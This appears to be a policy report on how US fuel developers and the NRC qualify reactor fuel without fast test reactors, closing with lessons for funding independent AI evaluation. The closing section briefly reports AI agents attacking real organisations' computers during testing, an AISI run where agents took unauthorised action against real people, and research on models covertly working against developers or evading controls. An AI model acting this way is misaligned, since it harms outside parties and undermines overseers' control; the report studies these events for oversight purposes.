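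The fuel is uranium with 10 per cent zirconium by weight. Zirconium helps the metal keep its shape and raises the temperatures at which the fuel melts and at which fuel and steel react to form a liquid. But it could not stop fission gas from making the fuel swell. Once gas bubbles fill about 30 per cent of the fuel, they join up and the gas escapes. The designers therefore left room for swelling by filling only 75 per cent of the space inside the cladding with fuel, and added a long empty section to collect the gas. Liquid sodium fills the gap between the fuel and the cladding and carries heat across it until the fuel swells enough to touch the cladding.

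The cladding is HT-9 steel, which designers adopted in the late 1980s. In the FFTF tests, HT-9 tubes widened a sixth to a tenth as much as tubes of D9, an improved version of 316 stainless steel.

The United States has irradiated about 130,000 metallic fuel pins, which TerraPower divides roughly into four groups:

| Group of pins | Number | Share of the space inside the cladding filled with fuel | Burnup (per cent of heavy atoms split) |
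|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | 90,000 | 85 per cent or more | 2.6 |
| Design with room to swell | 30,000 | 75 per cent | 8 |
| Same, with a larger diameter | 13,000 | 75 per cent | 10 |
| FFTF test pins with HT-9 cladding | 1,050 | 75 per cent | Up to about 15 |

The FFTF pins are the most relevant to a commercial reactor. Their fuel was 91 centimetres long, compared with 34 in EBR-II. The FFTF pins make up less than 1 per cent of the total, and the reactor shut down while this test programme was still under way.

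TerraPower plans to keep Type 1 fuel within the burnup that the old pins reached, which was about 15 per cent in FFTF. The company would have needed new tests to justify a much higher burnup for this kind of pin. It keeps its actual limits for burnup and radiation dose confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close Natrium will come to the highest values in the old data.

TerraPower plans long creep tests for conditions that the historical data do not cover, which suggests that its cladding will spend longer under load than the old pins did. One of the things the company knows least about is how radiation affects the welds on its control rod pins.

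TerraPower handles some of the uncertainty with pessimistic assumptions. For example, certain fission products move into the cladding and make its inner layer brittle, so engineers leave that layer out when they calculate the cladding's strength. Designers would probably do this even if they had a test reactor, but more data could let them assume a thinner damaged layer and run the fuel for longer.

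The old measurements also need checking, because the laboratories did not collect them under TerraPower's quality-assurance programme. TerraPower can show that the laboratories' programme was equivalent, compare the measurements with other data, ask independent experts to review them, or run confirmatory tests. Confirmatory tests on irradiated pins are the hardest option without a fast reactor. Argonne National Laboratory is leading the work on the EBR-II fuel data, using a process the NRC had already approved.

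TerraPower has enough old pins to hold some back for a blind check of its models, as the NRC recommends. A company with only a handful of samples could not spare any.

### What the NRC approved

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the NRC, reviewed the staff's draft evaluation in June 2024. According to its *Summary Report* (2024), comparison with the old data gave the committee confidence that the fuel would perform with adequate margin in normal operation and power surges. But TerraPower still had to set numerical limits for the fuel, and the committee found that "significant work remains" before the fuel could be qualified. It recommended that the NRC issue the evaluation with the staff's limitations and conditions.

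The committee considered surveillance important because some uncertainty would remain even after all the planned tests. TerraPower intends to examine fuel at intermediate stages, while its burnup is still within the range of the old data. If the fuel behaves differently than predicted, the company should find out before the fuel reaches its limit.

The committee was also concerned about the system that holds the fuel assemblies in position. Heat and radiation make assemblies bend, and small movements change the strength of the chain reaction. Natrium's restraint system is unique, and TerraPower will monitor it during operation to check its models. This monitoring would have been needed even with the VTR, because a test reactor could show how the steel swells and creeps, but only a full core can show how all the assemblies push against one another.

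The NRC released its final evaluation of the fuel report on 22 October 2024 (*TerraPower Final SE Fuel and Control Assembly Qualification*, 2024). The plant needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. The trade magazine POWER reported that the NRC's draft review of the plant included materials qualification among its open items. In November 2025, the NRC's advisory committee supported issuing the construction permit and agreed with the staff that TerraPower could complete the detailed design and qualify its technology later, before the review of the operating licence. A construction permit therefore does not mean that TerraPower has finished qualifying its fuel.

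TerraPower would probably have chosen a fuel like this even if the government had built the VTR, because the fuel's record was so good. Of 13,600 later pins in EBR-II, only 22 developed leaks on their own, and 19 of those were in tests designed to run the pins hot until they failed.

The lack of a fast test reactor limits later fuels more. TerraPower plans to introduce a modified pin, Type 1B, through lead test assemblies, apparently in Natrium. With a fast test reactor, it could have begun testing the pin before it had a power station.

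In *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, Edwin Lyman (2021) doubted that evidence from the old reactors could support even the first plant. He pointed out that EBR-II produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, while Natrium is designed for 840. Losing sodium from the core would have weakened the chain reaction in EBR-II but would strengthen it in Natrium. These differences are good reasons to test Natrium cautiously when it starts, but they are weaker objections to the fuel data, because a pin's swelling depends on its own temperature, burnup and dose, which the old reactors could reproduce.

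### Raising the burnup limit

American power companies want to take water-reactor fuel beyond the existing burnup limit of about 62 gigawatt-days per tonne, which would let them run reactors longer between refuellings and get more power from them. The main safety difficulty is that heavily used fuel can crumble and escape in a loss-of-coolant accident, as Halden's IFA-650 tests showed.

The NRC has nevertheless begun to approve higher burnup. It says that by July 2026 it had accepted supporting reports from Framatome, Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute.

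At least one of these approvals came with a significant restriction. Under Westinghouse's proposal, assemblies above the old limit may go only at the edge of the core, where fuel produces less power because more neutrons escape. According to the NRC's evaluation, this placement limits the fuel's maximum power and makes its behaviour in accidents easier to demonstrate. Cooler fuel is probably less likely to balloon and burst its cladding, so Westinghouse can avoid some of the conditions for which data are scarce. The power company gets more energy from its fuel but has less freedom in arranging the core.

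The NRC has also used expert judgement to decide which missing data matter most. In 2024 it convened a panel to list and rank the processes by which high-burnup fuel crumbles, moves and escapes from its cladding. The rankings cannot replace missing measurements, but the staff used them to direct further research and to draft guidance on the consequences of fuel escaping. With that guidance, an applicant could accept that some fuel may escape and analyse what happens next.

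The lack of test capacity explains part of the shortage of data, because no western reactor could run a loss-of-coolant test for about five years after Halden closed. But some of the missing measurements did not require a reactor. Furnace tests at Studsvik and Oak Ridge could probably have supplied many of the fragment-size measurements that the NRC's researchers lacked for fuel just below the current limit. Laboratories' and sponsors' choices about what to test and fund explain that gap better than Halden's closure does.

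### Tests in commercial power stations

Vendors of water-reactor fuel also rely on lead test assemblies. The NRC has licensed them at individual plants, and vendors have used the data in their applications for accident-tolerant fuel. In August 2022, the owner of Byron Unit 2 in Illinois asked to put a used test assembly back into the reactor for more irradiation. The NRC agreed in July 2023, according to its *Licensing Actions for Accident Tolerant Fuels*. This meant the vendor could obtain more heavily used fuel without using a test reactor.

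Lead test assemblies are a normal step in introducing a fuel, so their use alone is not evidence of a shortage of test reactors. Halden's closure made these tests more important, but vendors used them long before. In 2004, when Halden was still running, the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for Framatome ANP Topical Report BAW-10238(P)* approved a plan to test up to four assemblies of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel.

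They also cannot replace the earliest tests. Plant licences require fuel designs "shown by tests or analyses to comply with all fuel safety design bases". In 2018, an NRC employee formally objected to a draft letter to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, because the letter would have given this requirement a wholly new interpretation. A stricter requirement means a vendor must know more about its fuel before a power station can test it.

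The approach has worked well for small changes to existing fuel. By July 2026 the NRC had approved doped pellets (uranium dioxide with small amounts of other substances added) for every major vendor of water-reactor fuel and had allowed power companies to load them in full batches. The NRC's evaluation of Westinghouse's version, ADOPT, covers earlier irradiation programmes and ends with a list of limitations and conditions.

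Doped pellets are similar enough to ordinary ones that much of the old evidence remains useful. Silicon carbide cladding, a brittle ceramic, is a much greater change, and the NRC still wants a better understanding of how it breaks and how manufacturing affects it. A power company would take a larger risk by testing it in a commercial reactor, so the cladding's developers have a greater need for a test reactor.

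The NRC has approved 15 topical reports on accident-tolerant and advanced fuels since 2018, the year Halden closed. These approvals are strong evidence that vendors can license new fuel without Halden. They are weaker evidence about the fuel's performance, because vendors chose what to request and accepted conditions on the approvals.

### The NRC's need for independent evidence

The NRC has no test reactor of its own, but it took part in the Halden project, which gave it experimental results that no single applicant controlled. Jensen and colleagues say that one of Halden's main uses was answering regulators' questions.

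An applicant runs tests to support its own application, but a joint programme can look for problems that nobody has asked about. Halden's 2006 test, which found that fuel could crumble, used fuel with a burnup about 50% above the American limit. A vendor seeking a modest increase in that limit would have had little reason to run the test, and even less to publicise a result that raised doubts about fuel already in use.

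With Halden gone, the NRC has to rely more on data from applicants and the Department of Energy's laboratories. In discussing a 2025 study of how to store and transport accident-tolerant fuel, the NRC said that suitable data from applicants reduce the need for expanded independent evaluations and make licensing more efficient. Relying on applicants' data in this way may be reasonable for storage and transport, but it would be riskier as a general rule for fuel in a reactor.

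NRC staff can check an applicant's calculations with their own models, which may expose a bad formula but not necessarily a false measurement. A vendor could submit false data in good faith if the test operator had manipulated the results, as IFE did with results it gave private customers at Halden. If the NRC suspected a problem, it would need another reactor to repeat the test.

The Department of Energy can provide some independent evidence, but it also pays for much of the development of Natrium and accident-tolerant fuel. Unlike a vendor, its laboratories do not profit from a licence, but they have an interest in the success of the programmes they work on.

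Government researchers measured the EBR-II pins long before TerraPower designed Natrium, so they had no reason to make the results fit its application. But nobody can run new tests in EBR-II to settle a disagreement about those results.

### Why the NRC rejected Oklo's application

Oklo applied in March 2020 for a licence to build and operate the Aurora, a small fast reactor, at Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied information that the staff needed.

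The missing information was mainly about Oklo's safety analysis. According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the staff noticed gaps as soon as the application arrived. They accepted it anyway and planned a five-month first stage to settle four basic issues before the full review. Two of those issues were still unresolved at the end.

Oklo had a new method for choosing the maximum credible accident, the worst accident that the designers considered believable, but did not explain in enough detail how it had reached its results. The NRC holds equipment classified as safety-related to stricter standards. Oklo claimed that its reactor needed no such equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The NRC staff asked for the technical details behind this claim and considered the answers insufficient.

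Oklo requested a pause in December 2020. The following July it submitted two reports on its methods, which the NRC found too conceptual to review. The staff listed eight areas where they needed more information and held three public meetings to explain what they wanted. Oklo revised the reports in October, but the NRC found no substantial new information in them.

The denial letter does not mention a missing irradiation test or a facility that Oklo could not use. NRC staff did ask about heat transfer between the fuel and the heat pipes, sealed tubes that would carry heat out of the core. Oklo replied that a thermal bond between the fuel container and the pipe had to work well enough to carry the heat. Engineers could measure a new bond in an ordinary laboratory, though they might need a reactor to find out how radiation changes it. The NRC also asked which standards Oklo would use to design,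 build and test its safety equipment, a question Oklo could have answered without a test reactor.

Test capacity therefore probably played no part in the denial. However, the case does not show that Oklo had enough data on its fuel, because the NRC stopped before the full technical review and made no finding on whether the design was safe.

Oklo has since moved closer to TerraPower's approach. Oklo's *Principal Design Criteria for the Aurora Powerhouse* (2025) draws on decades of experience with EBR-II and FFTF. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that the company will make its first fuel from old EBR-II fuel. Reusing the metal gives Oklo a supply of enriched uranium, but the company must still show how the new fuel will behave.

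### Time, money and willingness

Developers can have gaps in their data even when a suitable test reactor exists. The Advanced Test Reactor, for example, has been available for testing TRISO fuel. The NRC approved a report on TRISO qualification from the reactor developer X-energy in 2023, and a second one in 2025 on how much radioactive material could escape in an accident. Even so, the NRC and its advisory committee identified areas where more data would improve understanding of the fuel's behaviour and reduce uncertainty.

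Long waits are often a separate problem from missing test capacity. The NRC published guidance on chromium-coated cladding in 2020, but Westinghouse did not submit its report on the cladding until July 2025, and the NRC was still reviewing it in June 2026. Part of the delay came from waiting for lead test rods to age in power stations, which would have taken a long time even with Halden open.

Other delays have nothing to do with irradiation. In 2025, Global Nuclear Fuel told the NRC that it could not finish its internal calculations for one report until 2026. At the company's request, the NRC resumed the review and issued its evaluation anyway. The NRC took about 21 months to release its final evaluation of TerraPower's fuel report, although the company had asked for about a year. Missing test results probably did not cause that delay, because the report was largely a plan for obtaining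 them.

Funding affects an applicant's ability to prepare an application as well as to run tests. TerraPower used a federal grant to develop its method for qualifying metallic fuel, according to its *Advanced SFR Type 1 Fuel Pin Qualification Plan* (2021). A smaller company might have access to the same old data but lack the staff to check them and turn them into an application.

Owners may be less willing to test once a plant is running. In the 1990s the NRC expected designers of sodium-cooled reactors to test a prototype. Lyman worried that the owner of a commercial plant would be reluctant to run tests that reduced its income. He quoted TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, as saying that revenue would be a big part of the case for private investment. TerraPower has committed itself to surveillance and monitoring, so there is no sign of that reluctance yet. But the pressure not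 to test will be stronger when shutting down to inspect fuel means losing electricity sales. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that, before the reactor first operates and sales are at stake, the NRC approve a detailed plan for monitoring Natrium's core restraint system.

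## Can new demonstration reactors do the work of a test reactor?

Since May 2025, the US government has encouraged companies to test their designs by building small reactors of their own. By late November 2026, seven new reactors had sustained a chain reaction, most of them at almost no power. These reactors can show that the parts of a design work together, which a capsule in a test reactor cannot. But they will take years to show how fuel and metal age, and other companies probably won't be able to use them.

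### The push for company-built reactors

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy that month. One, Executive Order 14301, required the Department of Energy to speed up test reactors on its own sites and to start a pilot programme outside the national laboratories, according to POWER's *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026). The goal was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

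The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). The companies pay for their own reactors and need the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. Before a reactor can start, the department must approve its safety analysis and check that the operators are ready.

| Reactor | Developer | First critical in 2026 | Site | Design or purpose |
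|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | April–May | Nevada | Microreactor experiment |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho | TRISO fuel, graphite core, sodium heat pipes |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah | TRISO fuel, helium coolant |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho | Low-enriched uranium dioxide, water moderator, helium coolant |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho | Full-scale core for a sodium-cooled design |
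| Groves-1 | Oklo | 5 August | Texas | Isotope test reactor |
| eVinci test reactor | Westinghouse | 24 August | Nevada | One-fifth-scale model |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced the four June and July starts and said they exceeded the President's goal. The other three dates come from Freedom Bunker's count. On a strict reading of the goal, the department may have missed it, because three of the four reactors were at Idaho National Laboratory and only Ward 250 was outside the national laboratory system.

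The companies built quickly. *Aalo Atomics Completes Construction Of Critical Test Reactor In Idaho* (Kraev, 2026) reports that Aalo broke ground in September 2025, so it took about ten months to reach criticality, though Aalo's president said eight. No irradiation facility described so far has opened nearly as fast.

Idaho National Laboratory also offers companies a building called DOME (Demonstration of Microreactor Experiments), which opened in April 2026 and reuses the containment structure of the old fast reactor EBR-II. A company brings a complete reactor producing up to 20 megawatts of heat and pays for its own tests (Collins, 2026, *INL Opens DOME Nuclear Microreactor Test Bed for Industry Demonstrations*). The laboratory chooses companies through a yearly competition, based partly on whether they have fuel and a plan for regulatory approval. Companies share the building, but the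 neutrons for each company's tests must come from its own reactor.

### What a start at almost no power proves

Physicists describe a chain reaction by k, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous one. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is exactly 1.

POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) describes how Aalo approached criticality. Operators added fuel assemblies gradually and compared the neutron readings with their model's predictions until k reached 1. They planned to measure next how strongly each control rod affects the reaction, by what margin the rods can keep the reactor shut down, and how neutrons are distributed along the core. They also planned to deliberately create abnormal arrangements of the fuel or moderator. A developer can use these results to correct its computer codes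 before running the reactor at power.

Such experiments can produce a lot of data in a short time. In November 2025, Valar tested a separate core at the government's criticality centre in Nevada. In one week it achieved 10 critical configurations and ran 26 tests below criticality, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). Westinghouse repeated its eVinci test at 663 °C, which matters because temperature changes how readily materials absorb neutrons. But the cores contained fresh fuel, so these tests do not fill the gap the NRC found in critical experiments on irradiated fuel.

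The Department of Energy (2026) went too far when it said that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The test ran at almost no power, so the fuel needed little cooling and accumulated very few radioactive fission products. It therefore barely tested whether the reactor can remove heat and contain radioactive material, as a safe reactor must. John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, was more careful. In POWER's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026), he stresses that the test was neither electricity generation nor full-power operation, though every later step depends on it.

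Developers can test cooling without neutrons. Antares ran an electrically heated prototype at full thermal power for more than six months. Its chief executive, Jordan Bramble, said this was easier than nuclear testing because engineers needed no regulatory approval and could take the prototype apart to examine the materials. Aalo is building a non-nuclear prototype to circulate about 27 tonnes of hot sodium. Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR-300 testing facility progresses at INL* (2026) reports that Holtec, which is developing a more conventional water-cooled reactor, plans to start simulating accidents in its own test loops in Idaho in 2027.

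A company that combines such tests with a zero-power reactor can learn a great deal about its design, including how hot coolant corrodes fresh steel. It still won't know how the steel corrodes after years of radiation damage, or how the fuel behaves at high burnup.

### How much a demonstration ages its own materials

The next step is to run at power. Radiant's Kaleidos, a helium-cooled reactor that uses TRISO fuel, will be the first in DOME. Scenari Economici's *Il microreattore che sta per cambiare le regole dell'energia nucleare* reports that it produces about 3 megawatts of heat and that Radiant plans to run it for up to 150 hours at full power without operator intervention. The test campaign should last the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Radiant says each unit can run for up to five years before refuelling. If a unit runs constantly at full power for those five years, the test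 will give the fuel about 3 per cent of its planned burnup. Parts meant to last the unit's 20-year life will receive less than 1 per cent of their lifetime exposure.

None of these developers has given a damage rate for its steel. The table assumes, generously, that steel in a demonstration core suffers damage as fast as steel in a good position in the ATR, about 6 dpa a year:

| Exposure | Damage rate (dpa per year) | Dose (dpa) |
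|---|---|---|
| Aalo's planned 100-hour endurance run | 6, assumed | 0.07 |
| Kaleidos, 60 days at full power | 6, assumed | 1 |
| Antares's planned Mark-1, six months at full power | 6, assumed | 3 |
| One year in the ATR | 6 | 6 |
| One year in Russia's BOR-60 | 20 | 20 |
| One year in a dedicated fast test reactor, upper estimate | 50 | 50 |

The real dose in Kaleidos will probably be much lower. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases roughly 950 megawatt-days of heat, so a reactor that produces 3 megawatts for five years must split nearly 6 kilograms. Its core must therefore start with at least that much fissile material, and it produces at most about 0.5 megawatts per kilogram of it. The ATR produces about 2.6 megawatts per kilogram. The neutron flux in a reactor's fuel is roughly proportional to this power per kilogram. If the mix of fast and thermal neutrons is similar in the two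 reactors, steel in Kaleidos takes damage at no more than about a fifth of the ATR's rate, or 0.2 dpa in 60 days.

A low dose rate also means that developers need to test their materials only to a low dose. At 0.2 dpa in 60 days, steel in the core would take about 6 dpa in five years, far below the 100 dpa or more that fast-reactor developers need, so many microreactor developers can manage without a fast test reactor. The ATR could still give a sample that five-year dose in about a year, while the demonstration would need all five years because it ages its materials no faster than the commercial reactors that follow it.

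Testing steel in a demonstration reactor is slower, but full-size parts receive their dose at the right rate and from the right mix of neutrons, so engineers don't need filters or corrections for small samples. If the demonstration keeps running, owners of commercial units can also learn about problems before their own reactors reach the same age.

A demonstration reactor can give that warning only if it starts running long before the commercial units, and most companies don't plan such a gap. Antares wants to run Mark-1 for six months in 2027 and supply its first defence and space customers in 2028. It has already dismantled Mark-0 to make room for Mark-1. Radiant also expects its first deliveries in 2028, and it has exclusive use of DOME for only one year. Even a full year at full power would cover only a fifth of the time between refuellings of Radiant's reactor.

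Developers can accept short demonstrations partly because others have already tested their fuel. Bramble said Antares could move faster because it uses a "fully qualified fuel spec" from Project Pele, an earlier military microreactor programme. TRISO fuel in general had already undergone long tests in the ATR. Deployable switched from a more exotic concept to uranium dioxide enriched to 4.95 per cent, which is close to ordinary power-station fuel and has been studied for decades. The success of these companies is therefore weak evidence that the country needs fewer test reactors. A company with a new fuel or cladding would still need one.

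### Who can use the reactor and see the results

Halden's members could propose experiments and see the joint programme's results. The new programmes offer outsiders much less. Collins describes DOME as a place where developers collect data to validate their own designs and support their own licences, and mentions no test positions for other companies. Contracts will determine who owns the data, but a company that has paid for a reactor will presumably want to control them, since it has little reason to help a competitor.

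Adding other people's samples would also complicate the test and probably require extra shutdowns. Lyman's proposal to use Natrium for experiments raised the same difficulty. Groves-1 may be better suited to outside samples, since isotope producers make their products by exposing targets to neutrons. Idaho's own microreactor, MARVEL, may also be more open to them because the government owns it. In November 2026 the laboratory expected MARVEL to reach criticality in December.

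The NRC can learn about a demonstration before the company applies for a licence. According to the NRC, its staff observe the Energy Department's reviews and treat this like their usual discussions with future applicants. But the NRC says only that developers considering a commercial licence "may choose" to involve it early. A company whose reactor performs badly might drop the design and never apply. The NRC could then miss a result that mattered for other designs, whereas the Halden project gave it unwelcome results as well as welcome ones.

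A company is also unlikely to damage its own reactor on purpose, because pushing fuel to failure could contaminate the plant and end the programme. A test in TREAT risks only a small sample. Aalo plans to switch off pumps and change the power rapidly in Aalo-X, the 30-megawatt power plant that will follow its zero-power reactor. These safety tests are useful, since engineers need a complete reactor to see how its pumps, controls and core respond together, but they should leave the fuel intact.

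### Turning an Energy Department approval into a licence

A second order from May 2025, Executive Order 14300, told the NRC to create a faster way to approve reactor designs that the Energy Department or the military had tested and shown to work safely. It said the NRC should focus on new risks instead of revisiting those the other departments had already addressed.

In April, the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would give applicants another way to satisfy section 50.43(e), which requires evidence on new designs. An applicant could cite an earlier authorisation together with successful testing, but would have to explain how that work meets the NRC's requirements and account for changes in the design, site or hazards. For applications under Part 53, the newer rules for advanced reactors, the evidence would also have to account for the conditions that safety features would face throughout the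 plant's life, which a 60-day test cannot do by itself.

The NRC issued the final rule on 22 October 2026, and it takes effect on 25 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The chairman, Ho Nieh, aims to review a new design in about 18 months and a repeat design in 12. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that voluntary guidance for applicants took effect on 23 November. An earlier draft would have let the staff adjust how deeply they review features another department had examined, according to National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026).

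Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power, and several allies argued that the proposal would change the safety standard for approval. Other critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, opponents worried that the rule could bypass independent oversight, that some of the data might be classified, and that DOE and DOD accept different levels of risk and have different containment requirements. Supporters, including Valar, complained that ordinary licensing was slow and expensive.

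The NRC responded by adding a subsection stating that safety standards do not change, and said it would still review each application independently. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* confirms that applicants must still identify differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant. This answers the objection that the rule itself lowers the standard, but it doesn't settle how thorough the reviews will be. The NRC has lost many experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace the senior people who had left. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had pressed for long-term monitoring at Natrium.

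The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports the new route, also warned that the route would need more than efficiency to succeed.

The staff can follow the President's order and still ask hard questions about ageing. If a demonstration ran for 60 days, the Energy Department has not tested what happens to the fuel after five years. Ageing of the fuel is therefore a new risk for a commercial licence, even if the design is identical. An applicant could address it with data from a test reactor, a limit on how long the fuel stays in use, or regular inspections. But a busy reviewer may wrongly treat a successful demonstration as evidence about the plant's whole life.

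### The missing fast neutrons

The demonstrations have so far done little for developers of fast reactors. The four reactors that started in June and July all contain graphite or water, which slow neutrons down. Aalo's sodium tests may help other companies with pumps and welds, but not with radiation damage. DOME could not house a replacement as powerful as EBR-II, which produced about three times as much heat as DOME allows.

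A company could still try to build a fast test reactor elsewhere. The Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which succeeded the pilot programme in March 2026, accepts reactor projects in Idaho and at other sites. The department's faster approvals might shorten the wait for such a reactor, but the company would have to pay for it and then find enough customers to keep it running. Halden struggled to find enough even with 20 member countries, so a private owner would probably need the government to pay for test space every year.

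## What does this history suggest about capacity to evaluate AI?

Governments face a similar choice about how much independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI) to pay for, and whether to keep it available before anyone urgently needs it. An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, to help people judge whether the system is safe to train further or release. For example, evaluators check whether a model, the trained program at the centre of an AI system, can break into computers or evade its developer's controls.

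The history of test reactors offers some useful lessons for evaluating AI, mostly about funding and independence. But a reactor company that lacks evidence may have to wait or accept restrictions, whereas an AI developer can often release its system anyway. A shortage of test reactors therefore delays new products, while a shortage of AI evaluators mostly leaves governments and the public knowing less about products already in use. These are inferences from two very different fields, and the evidence about AI is only a few years old.

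### Evaluators in late 2026

Britain has the strongest public evaluator. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It tests leading models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its existing annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

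The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding slightly higher, at $11 million. NIST wants to expand the centre, and the same update puts the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

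Several private organisations also evaluate models. METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce examines the quality of safety tests, and Goodfire, a company, studies what happens inside a model as it runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements in November 2026 for all four to work inside the company.

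| Evaluator | Known resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK government) | 100+ technical staff, £66 million a year | Leading models before release |
| CAISSI (US government) | $10–11 million a year | A role in federal testing before release |
| Apollo Research | Six people at OpenAI for four months | Selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | One agreed assessment at OpenAI, with another under discussion | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
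| Transluce | Six weeks at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models and OpenAI's own safety tests |
| Goodfire | Researchers working at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for good results.

Apollo Research's team will provide two person-years of work. That is a small effort for a company that trains and uses many models, but it may be enough to find serious problems if the team can look in the right places.

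### Running out of hard tasks

METR's main test suite shows how quickly an evaluator can reach the limit of what it can measure. METR gives each model tasks from a set of 228 and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

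To estimate h, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, so that the model completes some and fails others. But only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

Five tasks can establish little about a model. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each, and its true chance of success is 50 per cent. It will complete four or five of them about 19 per cent of the time. A much better model, with an 80 per cent chance, will complete three or fewer about 26 per cent of the time. An evaluator could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. Repeating the attempts helps, but the same five tasks may suit one model for reasons unrelated to their length.

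METR can still say that a model's time horizon is probably at least 16 hours, but not whether it is 20 hours or 60. A government that set a legal limit at 40 hours would therefore not know which models had crossed it. Reactor applicants face the same difficulty when they extend a fuel model beyond its data.

METR can raise the limit of what it can measure much faster than a fuel developer can. It needs longer tasks, and skilled people to establish how long they take. Twenty 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 2,400 hours. That is somewhat more than a year of one person's work, which is affordable. But models may improve while METR is preparing the new tasks, and soon complete most of those too.

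### Paying before the need is obvious

Britain set up its institute in 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Three years later, AI agents (models that use software tools to act on their own) attacked real organisations' computers during testing and training at leading companies. By then the British government had an experienced team to consult, and in November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish its warning about the growing risks. The United States has more of the leading AI companies, but its centre was still waiting for funding to expand.

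Britain's institute is the clearest evidence in AI for funding evaluation capacity early. It is only one case, and nobody knows how well Britain would have coped if it had started in 2026. But an institute founded then would have had to recruit staff, build secure computer systems and negotiate access to models in the middle of a crisis.

AI evaluation is also cheap by nuclear standards. The lowest cost estimate for the VTR would fund AISI at its existing budget for about 30 years, so cost is a poor reason to neglect AI evaluation.

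However, a government that invests early can buy the wrong thing. The VTR was designed to run for 60 years, but no set of AI tests will stay useful for even six. It is probably better to fund staff, computing and secure facilities for several years than to fund particular tests, so that evaluators can replace the tests as often as they need to. AISI says it has long-term funding commitments, while CAISI's funding depends on a yearly decision by Congress, as the VTR's did.

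Private evaluators could also face Halden's problem of fixed costs and unreliable income. An evaluator that depends on projects lasting six weeks or four months needs donors or governments to pay its staff between projects.

### Depending on one contractor

Every AI evaluator is easier to replace than Halden's loss-of-coolant rig, because anyone with the code and enough computing power can reproduce a test. AISI releases many of its tools for free, including a general-purpose testing program, Inspect. But a dangerous test also needs a secure environment, trained staff and access to the model, and few organisations have all of these.

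Accounts of two test incidents in 2026, one involving Meta and the other Google, named the same contractor, a security company called Irregular. A contractor that does more of the industry's testing will be present at more of its accidents, so this doesn't show that Irregular was to blame for either incident. But if several developers use one contractor, a mistake in its systems could affect tests of all their models. A loss of confidence in the contractor could also stop several companies' tests at once.

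Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, temporarily halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities in 2026. The halt was a sensible precaution while the company dealt with problems in its testing, but it also cut off outside evidence about one of the models' most worrying abilities. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter in a fuel test that takes years, but it could be a large part of the time available to test an AI model before its release.

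Public evaluators can have accidents too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it and published an account a week later.

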